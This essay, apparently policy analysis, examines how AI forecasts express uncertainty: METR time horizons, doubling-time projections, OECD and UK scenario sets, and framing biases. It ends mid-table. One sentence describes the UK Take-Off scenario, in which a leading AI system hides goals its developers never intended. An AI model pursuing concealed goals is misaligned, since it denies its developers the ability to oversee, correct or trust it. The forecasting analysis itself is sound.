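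In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a single best figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. One group saw only that figure. A second group also saw a numerical range, which was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 in the unemployment text. A third group also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty and 4.31 with the numerical range, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trust in the number fell to 3.51 with the vague sentence. The numerical range also left trust in the report's writers unchanged, while the vague sentence lowered it slightly.

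*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger international study of COVID-19 statistics, which began with 10,519 people. It again found that numerical ranges did little harm.

This is a good reason to prefer a range to a vague phrase, but not to leave out the central estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues always showed participants a central figure in their first experiment, and the unemployment range was only about 5% either side of it. The experiment can't show how people react to "two to six" with no central figure. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the width of the range and found no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, so readers may not take much notice of how wide a range is.

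When a range has no central estimate, readers decide for themselves which values are likely. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), the psychologists Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory found that people differ widely in these judgements. Adding a best estimate made people more likely to think that values near the middle were more probable than those at the ends. Van der Bles and colleagues also cite research in which people's existing beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected how they interpreted a range. Readers of a range such as "two to six" can easily focus on the high end if they already expect fast progress, or on the low end if they are sceptical.

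Even a reader with no opinion may misjudge the central estimate if given only a range, for example by assuming it is the midpoint. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates of how much AI capability rises each year for a given amount of training compute, ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's own scale. The midpoint is 0.85, but the paper also reports the median, which is about 0.4.

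### When there is no honest middle

The economist Charles Manski, of Northwestern University, has made the strongest case for publishing intervals. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticised analysts who give governments exact predictions that depend on assumptions nobody can check. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate, published without a range, that a large health reform would reduce deficits by about $140 billion over ten years. Politicians often prefer a single number. Manski likes to retell a story in which President Lyndon Johnson rejects a range that an economist offers him.

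Manski's own method starts with what the data show under the weakest assumptions. Suppose a pollster contacts 1,000 people and 800 answer, of whom 480 support a policy. Support among all 1,000 is 48% if none of the other 200 support the policy and 68% if all of them do. The data don't show where in that range the true figure falls. The pollster can get a single figure of 60% by assuming that people who didn't answer have the same views as those who did, but that figure depends on the assumption. The data give no reason to choose the midpoint, 58%, either.

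On some questions about AI, an average of expert forecasts can mislead. Suppose half of a panel thinks AI research automation will set off a feedback loop and expects efficiency to improve 50x a year, while the other half expects 3x. Nobody on the panel expects the average, 26.5x, and a government that prepared for it might be badly prepared for both 3x and 50x. It would be better to report both estimates, with the reason for each.

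This argument doesn't justify leaving a central estimate out of the Safety Report's key point on efficiency. The evidence supported one, and the Safety Report gives it a few pages later. The argument is a much better justification for the IPCC's decision in 2013 not to give a central estimate, because the panel had two conflicting bodies of evidence and told readers so.

Governments can also make decisions without a central estimate. Manski suggests minimising the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between how a choice turns out and how the best choice would have turned out. Suppose the town from earlier can build a low wall for $10 million or a 6-metre wall for $20 million, and a flood over the low wall would do $100 million of damage. If the flood is small, the high wall wastes $10 million. If it is large, the low wall costs $90 million more than the high one, including flood damage.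 By this rule, the town should build the high wall whichever flood is more likely, provided it knows that 6 metres is the outer limit. If 6 metres is only the top of the middle half of expert forecasts, the calculation leaves out the most damaging floods.

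## Projections that hold only if a trend continues

Writers who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still work out where a given rate would lead. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every seven months. They write that if this continues, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The United Nations panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months and writes that, if that rate continues, AI agents "will soon complete tasks" that take human programmers days or weeks.

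These are conditional projections. They state what will happen if a named trend continues, but not how likely the trend is to continue.

### Why people who disagree can both sign

Experts can accept the Safety Report's sentence without believing the trend will continue, whether they think AI companies will run out of money next year or expect AI research automation to speed everything up. If the trend does continue, the projection follows by arithmetic, since anything that doubles every seven months grows about 170-fold in 52 months.

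For the same reason, events can't prove the sentence wrong. If AI systems still can't complete days-long tasks in 2030, the trend will not have continued, and the sentence will still be true. Superforecasters in METR's pilot study made a riskier conditional forecast, giving an 18% chance of acceleration if AI outperformed people on month-long projects. They had to use their judgment because arithmetic doesn't connect those two events.

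To turn a conditional projection into a forecast, an official needs the probability of the "if" and some idea of what happens otherwise. Here are two imaginary experts who both accept the Safety Report's sentence:

| What happens to the trend | Chance of days-long tasks by 2030 in that case | First expert's probability | Second expert's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It slows | 10% | 70% | 10% |
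| It continues | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| It speeds up | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| Overall chance of days-long tasks by 2030 | | 37% | 91% |

The second expert thinks the trend will probably not continue, but is almost sure of the projected result because progress faster than the trend would also produce it. An official who learned only of this expert's doubt about the trend would wrongly conclude that the expert also doubted the result.

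### How METR measures a time horizon

Both projections use the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method has four steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
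2. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original curve as

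*log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t*

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, α reflects the system's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β. If β stays the same from one system to the next, so does this factor, and both horizons double at the same pace.

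The time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Bengio and colleagues give a 2025 horizon of 2.5 hours at 50% success but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. A curve through 2.5 hours and 30 minutes would reach 90% at about 12 minutes and 99% at about 43 seconds. The 99% figure is only illustrative, because METR does not have enough very short tasks to measure it. But it shows why a government office that needs reliable work should not plan around the 50% horizon.

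The UN panel gives no success rate with its projection. The Safety Report's task length of 30 minutes is for an 80% success rate, while GO-Science's 12 hours, for February 2026, is for a 50% success rate. An official who compared the two would see a 24-fold increase within months, although most of the difference comes from the success rates.

### Weaknesses of the measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had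 mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and an automatic test. The people METR timed were new to the tasks, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

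The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the version METR used until May 2026 lacked valid timings, so an expert's value was used instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic timing error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

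An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. If that doubling time is seven months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves a milestone about eight months earlier or later. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong as well.

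### Two working weeks or two working years

The projection itself takes one line. If the horizon at 80% success was 30 minutes in September 2025, then after *m* months, with a doubling time of *d* months, it is

*30 minutes × 2^(m/d)*

January 2030 is 52 months after September 2025. The working time below assumes 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year.

| Doubling time | Doublings by January 2030 | Horizon at 80% success | Working time |
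|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7.4 | 86 hours | about two weeks |
| 4 months | 13 | 4,100 hours | about two years |

The UN panel's range of "four to seven months" covers both rows, which differ almost fiftyfold. The Safety Report's "several days" fits only the first row. A system that can program for two weeks without help can do useful contract work, while one that can do so for two years could build large products from start to finish.

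The projected dates for reaching a given horizon differ much less than the horizons projected for 2030. The 80% horizon reaches a 40-hour week in May 2029 if it doubles every seven months, and in October 2027, only 19 months earlier, if it doubles every four. "Week-long tasks between late 2027 and mid-2029" would therefore be more useful to an official than any horizon for 2030.

The four-month and seven-month doubling times probably come from different periods of the same data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or roughly 6.9, 6.1 and 4.4 months. If so, choosing between four and seven months means choosing between the recent trend and the long-term one, and two experts who both accept that "the trend continues" may have different trends in mind.

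### A formula that runs out in 2031

If doubling times have been getting shorter, perhaps that is the trend to continue. In an annex to the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues include an accelerating case in which each doubling is 10% faster than the one before. Suppose this means that each takes 0.9 times as long as the last, starting from seven months. The doublings then take 7 months, 6.3, 5.7, 5.1 and so on, and the total is

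*7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + ... = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months*

By January 2030 the horizon is about 3,800 hours, close to the result for a constant doubling time of four months. From the 52nd doubling on, each one takes less than a day. Infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, so the horizon grows without limit as July 2031 approaches, and the formula has no finite value after that.

The formula must stop describing real progress some time before the 70 months are up, because AI can't become infinitely capable in July 2031. It describes how the doubling time changes and includes nothing about chips, electricity or the time an experiment takes, so it can't be used to predict when one of these will limit progress and the formula will stop holding.

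The result is also very sensitive to the 10% figure. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon in January 2030 is about 265 hours. If each takes 15% less, the projected horizon becomes infinite in July 2029, so the formula gives no answer for January 2030. The phrase "10% faster" is also ambiguous. If it means a 10% higher speed, each doubling takes about 0.91 times (1/1.1) as long as the last. The date when the horizon becomes infinite then moves to February 2032, and the horizon in January 2030 drops to about 1,800 hours. Nobody can measure the change in doubling times precisely enough to choose between these cases.

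An unlimited time horizon is conceivable, however. An AI system that succeeded at 80% of software tasks, however long they were, would have no finite 80% horizon, and people who expect AI to match the best human teams expect something like this eventually. In METR's early data, which covered systems released between 2019 and March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show where a ceiling might be.

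The evidence for acceleration is stronger now. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But METR also acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

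Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in that investigation, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". This projection is also conditional, and its condition is demanding. A single doubling of the rate could be the start of compounding acceleration or a one-off jump.

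### From four minutes to 12 hours

GO-Science's figures imply a more recent doubling time of about three months. The 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months. That is faster than either rate in the UN panel's range. If the 80% horizon doubled exactly every three months, it would reach about 41 working years in January 2030.

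A growth rate calculated from only two points may not be typical. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes as well, so starting from GPT-4 spreads the same growth over an additional year. The table shows several possible starting points, each paired with the same endpoint of 12 hours in February 2026. The results are rough because METR revised its tasks during this period.

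| Starting point | 50% horizon at the start | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.7 months |
| GO-Science's figure, March 2024 | 4 minutes | 3.1 months |
| o3, April 2025 | 110 minutes | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 5 hours | 2.0 months |

Someone could use the last row to argue for fast progress or the first to argue against it, but the last row is nearly worthless. The 12 hours is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Over the ten weeks since Opus 4.5, that interval allows a doubling time anywhere between three weeks and two and a half years. Over GO-Science's 23 months, it allows only 2.3 to 3.6 months.

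A long window also makes corrections less important. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. If GO-Science had used a figure of 15 hours instead of 12, the doubling time would have been 2.9 months instead of 3.1.

Starting at 4 minutes creates a further problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Nearly three of the 7.5 doublings took place within it, so GO-Science's figures probably exaggerate how much AI improved. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

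### The latest measurements

By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the 80% horizon would be about 11,000 hours, or five and a half working years, in January 2030. The reported doubling time is already below the range of four to seven months that the UN panel published less than five months earlier.

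The UN panel's projection has held up so far. Starting from 12-hour tasks in February 2026, its range implies week-long tasks between September 2026 and February 2027. The comparison is loose because the two measurements use different tasks and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

The update also covers work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. METR rates the newest system "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

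Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between tests and ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's chart for the same models. At 80% success, the chart-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the real-work horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

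The Safety Report's trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time doubles every seven months, implies a length of two hours for November 2026. The chart-based estimate for Google's model is about six hours, so the projection was too low for tidy test tasks. But it was far too high for the companies' own work, where the length is still below the 30 minutes at which the projection started.

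One objection to the real-work figures, which Naam discusses, is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was. A constant gap between the real-work and chart-based horizons would also only delay the projected date, and a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate. But the gap grew, which is more serious for anyone relying on the trend. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon increased much more slowly than the chart-based estimates. If that continues, projections from test tasks will become less and less informative about real work.

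### What readers do with the "if"

Readers who don't know how likely a trend is to continue have to guess. Many will probably treat it as close to certain, because it seems normal for a trend that has lasted for years to continue. The wording can encourage this. The Safety Report says in its key points that AI systems "will be able to" complete multi-day tasks by 2030 if the current rate continues, but says in its main text that they "could". Officials who repeat the sentence in a meeting can also easily leave out the "if".

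People can mistake a conditional projection for a forecast, as they did with the US budget in 2001. That January, the Congressional Budget Office projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the following ten years, provided that tax and spending laws stayed the same. Supporters of a large tax cut cited the surpluses as money the government could afford to give back, and Congress passed the cut that May, so the condition no longer held. After a recession, two wars and a financial crisis, the ten years ended with total deficits of about $6 trillion.

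Other readers may dismiss a conditional projection as speculation, which can be just as serious a mistake. Someone who ignored the seven-month trend in early 2025 because trends always end would have been right that the pace would change, but it sped up rather than slowed down.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how to deal openly with the possibility that a trend won't continue. In January the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have accelerated, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. An official could plan with those numbers, and anyone could check them. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is right at the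 upper end of the forecast range, so the forecast was visibly but modestly too low.

Bengio and colleagues would find it harder to give such a forecast, because they report little expert consensus on which path is most likely. But they could have asked each expert for the probability that the doubling time would stay between four and seven months until 2030, and printed the spread of answers next to the projection. They could also have given the result for both rates:

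In September 2025, AI systems completed 30-minute software tasks about 80% of the time. If the length of tasks they can complete at that success rate doubles every seven months, it will reach about two working weeks by January 2030, or about two working years if it doubles every four months. These figures are for self-contained test tasks, and AI does much worse on ordinary work.

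## Sets of scenarios without probabilities

A scenario covers more than a conditional projection, which follows a single trend. It is a coherent description of one possible future, offered for planning and not as a prediction. Writers usually publish several as a set. The OECD and the UK's Government Office for Science both published sets in 2026 without attaching probabilities to the scenarios.

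### How the OECD built its four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues drew on a literature review, interviews with nine experts and standard foresight methods, such as mapping the forces that drive a technology. They also extended recent trends in test results, but only as one input among several. They used information up to October 2025.

The scenarios use the OECD's AI capability indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, the scores are the same in 2030. If it slows, AI reaches 4 in language and 3 in most other abilities by then. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 in everything except physical manipulation and robotics, where it reaches 4.

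Each scenario comes with a historical analogue and two variants in which some abilities improve more than others. In one variant of the slow-progress scenario, for example, simple robots learn to cope with clutter and changing weather.

### The UK's five scenarios and three trajectories

GO-Science starts from six "critical uncertainties": capability, access to the best models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Each has a scale from 1 to 5. A scenario is a story about 2030 based on a combination of positions on the six scales.

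The five stories fall into three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Stories on the same trajectory have AI that can do much the same things, but the consequences differ. In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best, and attackers outpace defenders. Progress continues in Augmented Growth, where people stay involved in most tasks, and in Transformation Economy, where they lose large numbers of office jobs. In Take-Off, the only story on the third trajectory, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system hides goals that its developers never intended.

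| OECD scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical analogue | UK scenarios with a similar pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Much like the best systems of 2025 | Airliner speeds after 1960 | None |
| Slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continues | Does many month-long professional tasks under general direction | Computing power on chips | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
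| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 | Take-Off |

The UK set has no scenario in which AI progress stalls. Even its lowest capability score represents AI that is "substantially more capable" than in 2026. The two sets, published four months apart, differ in the lowest level of capability they include, although both are presented as covering plausible futures.

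The other similarities between the OECD and UK scenarios are weak evidence that either set is right, because some of the same people and organisations contributed to both. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was an outside reviewer of the UK set. The AI Security Institute helped to build the UK set, and one of its staff, Jonas Sandbrink, gave the OECD an interview.

### What changed between the two UK sets

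GO-Science wrote an earlier set of scenarios for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and published it in April 2025. For GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), experts voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and informative from a shortlist of 13, rather than the five most likely.

The office made several changes in 2026:

- It separated job losses from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without dismissing people.
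- It replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, on the grounds that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint".
- It turned AI "Wild West" into Open Frontier and cut the capability score from 3 to 1, so that the scenario would represent a slowdown.
- It merged two overlapping scenarios about very capable and dangerous AI into Take-Off.
- It added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. The earlier set had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, to give policymakers problems to solve.

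Two of the five scenarios in the earlier set had the top capability score, but only one does now. The number fell because two scenarios were too similar, and GO-Science writes that capabilities "advanced dramatically" between the two sets. Someone who counted scenarios would wrongly conclude that GO-Science considered very capable AI half as likely as before.

### Reasons for leaving the probabilities out

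Hobbs and colleagues write that "probabilities are not assigned to the different scenarios" because of "the uncertainty regarding future AI trajectories". GO-Science calls likelihoods "outside the scope" of its work. It distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and it thinks no calculation can resolve uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921. A casino faces risk because it knows the odds at roulette, while someone starting an unusual business faces uncertainty.

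The OECD's reason for not assigning probabilities is weak on its own, since people use probabilities because they are uncertain. But both documents contain better reasons, which neither presents as grounds for leaving probabilities out.

The probabilities of a set of scenarios add up to 100% only if exactly one of them must happen. GO-Science says its scenarios are "not mutually exclusive", and the future could move from one to another. Hobbs and colleagues say theirs don't cover every possibility. For example, AI could improve rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, which would fit parts of two or three scenarios.

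A detailed story is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Slow Burn, for example, includes a market correction in 2028 and populist parties that campaign against AI. Each extra detail makes the whole story less probable, but can make it more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together can't be more probable than either one alone.

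The UK scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI, an assumption GO-Science called "implausible" in its own earlier set. A probability for one of these scenarios would therefore apply to a future that GO-Science does not expect.

These are good reasons not to put a number on Open Frontier as a whole, but much weaker reasons not to say how likely different rates of progress are. The pace of progress depends little on UK policy, and anyone can divide it into ranges that don't overlap. The OECD's four scenarios are almost entirely about that pace. Hobbs and colleagues come close to judging the likelihood of one of them, a stall. Among their reasons against it, they write that some new algorithms are "likely" to advance capabilities and that larger training runs are "still likely" to bring at least some improvement, which presumably makes a stall unlikely.

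The OECD's February 2026 paper suggests that if progress stalls, AI in mid-2030 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person four hours. GO-Science's figure for that month was already 12 hours. In the slow scenario, the 2030 figure is two days, which the OECD counts as 48 hours, and METR's latest measurements are not far below that, at about a working week. These are tidy test tasks, and progress could still stall in 2027, but a stall at roughly the level of 2025, as the OECD described, can no longer happen in software. Because the OECD gave its four scenarios no probabilities, it has none to lower for the stall, and readers still see the same four plausible futures as in February.

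### How the experts' expectations dropped out

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people: Yoshua Bengio, Fredrik Heintz, Hiroshi Ishiguro, Nick Jennings, Susan Leavy, Gopal Ramchurn, Stuart Russell, Jonas Sandbrink and Álvaro Soto. Sandbrink is at the AI Security Institute, and the other eight are at universities. The OECD chose them for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. None of them is from a leading AI company or is a professional forecaster.

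The interviewers asked eight questions, including what peak performance each expert expected by 2030 and when, if ever, AI would exceed people at most abilities with little human input. They did not ask for probabilities or a choice between scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues compared the answers with the scenarios and found that they matched the middle two, "slows" and "continues".

That finding gets lost in stages:

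1. It appears on page 40 of the OECD paper, in a short chapter on which futures are plausible.
2. The paper's executive summary says that the experts agreed that nobody could discount any scenario, and that they had little confidence in their predictions. It leaves out what they predicted.
3. Bengio and colleagues print all four scenarios in the 2026 Safety Report and call them "all plausible". They don't mention the experts' expectations anywhere in their section on 2030.
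4. The Safety Report's executive summary reduces the scenarios to one sentence.

The OECD's web page for the paper, where many readers will start, also mentions only four scenarios for "possible AI trajectories".

Bengio and colleagues report little consensus on which scenario is most likely. This is defensible, because nine people are not a representative sample and an assistant that needs clear instructions is very different from a system that works alone for a month. But they could have added a sentence telling officials what the nine expected.

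### What the overlap between the experts implies

All the interviewees except Ishiguro and Sandbrink also chair or advise the Safety Report, and the OECD thanks that report's two lead writers for their input. Both documents describe all four scenarios as plausible, but an official who reads both is getting the views of largely the same people.

The overlap doesn't mean that the seven agree with one another or that they controlled either text. Hobbs and colleagues report "high heterogeneity" in the interviews. The OECD's staff wrote one text, and the senior advisers only reviewed the other.

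The overlap shows that the missing information about the experts' expectations was easy to get, because the Safety Report's team could have asked six of its own advisers what they expected. It doesn't show that anyone left this information out on purpose. Bengio knew what he had told the OECD, but not necessarily what the other eight had. The two documents came out in the same month, and the lead writers may have worked from a draft of the scenarios that did not yet include the finding.

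### Counting scenarios as if they were odds

Readers who get no probabilities may supply their own, most easily by treating every option as equally likely. Their estimate of the chance of rapid acceleration then depends on which list they read. It is 25% under the OECD's four scenarios, 20% under the UK's five and 33% under the UK's three trajectories.

England's health department used another set of scenarios, in work that GO-Science presents as an example for others. The department assumed high AI capability and included only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

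| List of options | Chance of the fastest progress | Chance of stalled or slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's four scenarios | 25% | 50% |
| UK's five scenarios | 20% | 40% |
| UK's three trajectories | 33% | 33% |
| Health department's three scenarios | 33% | 0% |

None of these numbers contains information about AI, but they could still change a decision. Suppose a programme costs £220 million and would save £1 billion if progress accelerates and nothing otherwise. Its expected savings exceed its cost if the chance of acceleration is above 22%. Going by these numbers, a reader of the OECD's list would approve the programme, a reader of the UK's five scenarios would reject it, and a reader of the UK's three trajectories would approve it.

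People do reason somewhat like this. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) reported five studies in which people gave probabilities for a list of events. The answers leaned towards equal probabilities for every event on the list, so the probability participants gave an event depended partly on how the researchers had divided up the alternatives. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know.

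Suppose a reader's knowledge supports a 10% chance of acceleration, but the reader settles on an estimate halfway between 10% and an equal share for each scenario. The estimate would be about 22% with three scenarios, 17.5% with four and 15% with five.

The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the number of options still influenced people when they gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one.

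The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. According to Peer Community In, a service that reviews research, a 2025 study of 603 Americans replicated closely related experiments. It confirmed the tendency in most cases, but the effects were smaller than in the original. Participants in all these studies also had to state probabilities. An official who reads a set of scenarios may never estimate a probability, or may simply remember the most dramatic story.

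People underestimate unlisted possibilities even more. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the diagram left out several major causes, people should have added those causes' probability to "all other problems", but they added far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Readers of the UK scenarios are similarly unlikely to assign much probability to a stall.

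### The 2001 dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists had this argument about 25 years ago. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. It gave no probabilities and did not single out any scenario as the most likely. The IPCC's 2001 assessment combined the scenarios with climate models and projected 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming between 1990 and 2100.

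In *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001), Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected that the IPCC had not said whether the chance of 5.8°C of warming was closer to one in ten or one in a thousand. He argued that a government would respond very differently to those two chances. If the experts who knew the scenarios best would not estimate the odds, he warned, people who knew less would do it for them. To illustrate the danger, he combined the scenarios with climate models in two simple ways, which gave a 23% and a 39% chance of more than 3.5°C of warming.

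Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, refused in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). Their case had three main parts:

- In the natural sciences, probabilities come from repeated measurements. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often the world's population peaks early.
- The assumptions in a scenario depend on one another. Analysts can't give separate odds for population, income and technology and then multiply them.
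- Numbers from experts would look like science but would only be opinion, and they would hide the uncertainty that the scenarios were there to show.

Schneider replied that nobody has measured frequencies for the future climate either, so every probability in the field is partly a judgment. He preferred judgments from people who would explain their reasoning.

Users soon did what he had predicted. That July, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for the same period. To calculate it, they had to assume how likely each scenario was, and they treated them all as equally likely.

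Later experience also partly supports Schneider. A newer set of climate scenarios, again without probabilities, included RCP8.5, which had very high emissions. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers used it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this use was misleading, because coal use was no longer growing as the scenario required, and they asked for scenarios to come with likelihoods. The IPCC noted in 2021 that researchers considered such high emissions unlikely.

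Grübler and Nakicenovic are right that reactions to a forecast can change the outcome. A warning that AI will take many jobs might lead governments to slow its adoption, and then the warning would look wrong. Their emissions scenarios, like the UK's AI scenarios, left out new policies for this reason. To solve this problem, a probability only needs a condition. "If governments adopt no new policies, the chance is about 20%" is clear, and policymakers who want to know what their policies would change need that number most.

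### Starting with the plan instead of the forecast

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out a way of using scenarios that avoids much of this dispute. It is meant for what they call deep uncertainty, in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how probable its possible futures are or how to value the results. The pace of AI progress meets at least the first two conditions.

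An ordinary analysis predicts the future and then looks for the best plan. Lempert's method, robust decision making, goes in the opposite direction:

1. Choose a plan, often the one already in place, and decide what would count as failure.
2. Use a computer model to run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, with many combinations of assumptions.
3. Look for what the failures have in common.
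4. Change the plan so that it fails less often, and test it again.
5. Compare the surviving plans, including what the extra protection costs.

Lempert and his RAND colleague David Groves used it with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan ran into trouble mainly when the region became much drier, climate change cut water imports, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could see that it should save more water early and watch for those three changes without knowing the exact odds of a drier climate.

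Suppose a government has to choose a retraining programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. The table gives the total cost of each choice in millions of pounds, including the harm from unemployment.

| Programme | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| Large | 150 | 150 | 200 | 140 |
| Small, but ready to expand | 30 | 110 | 240 | 40 |

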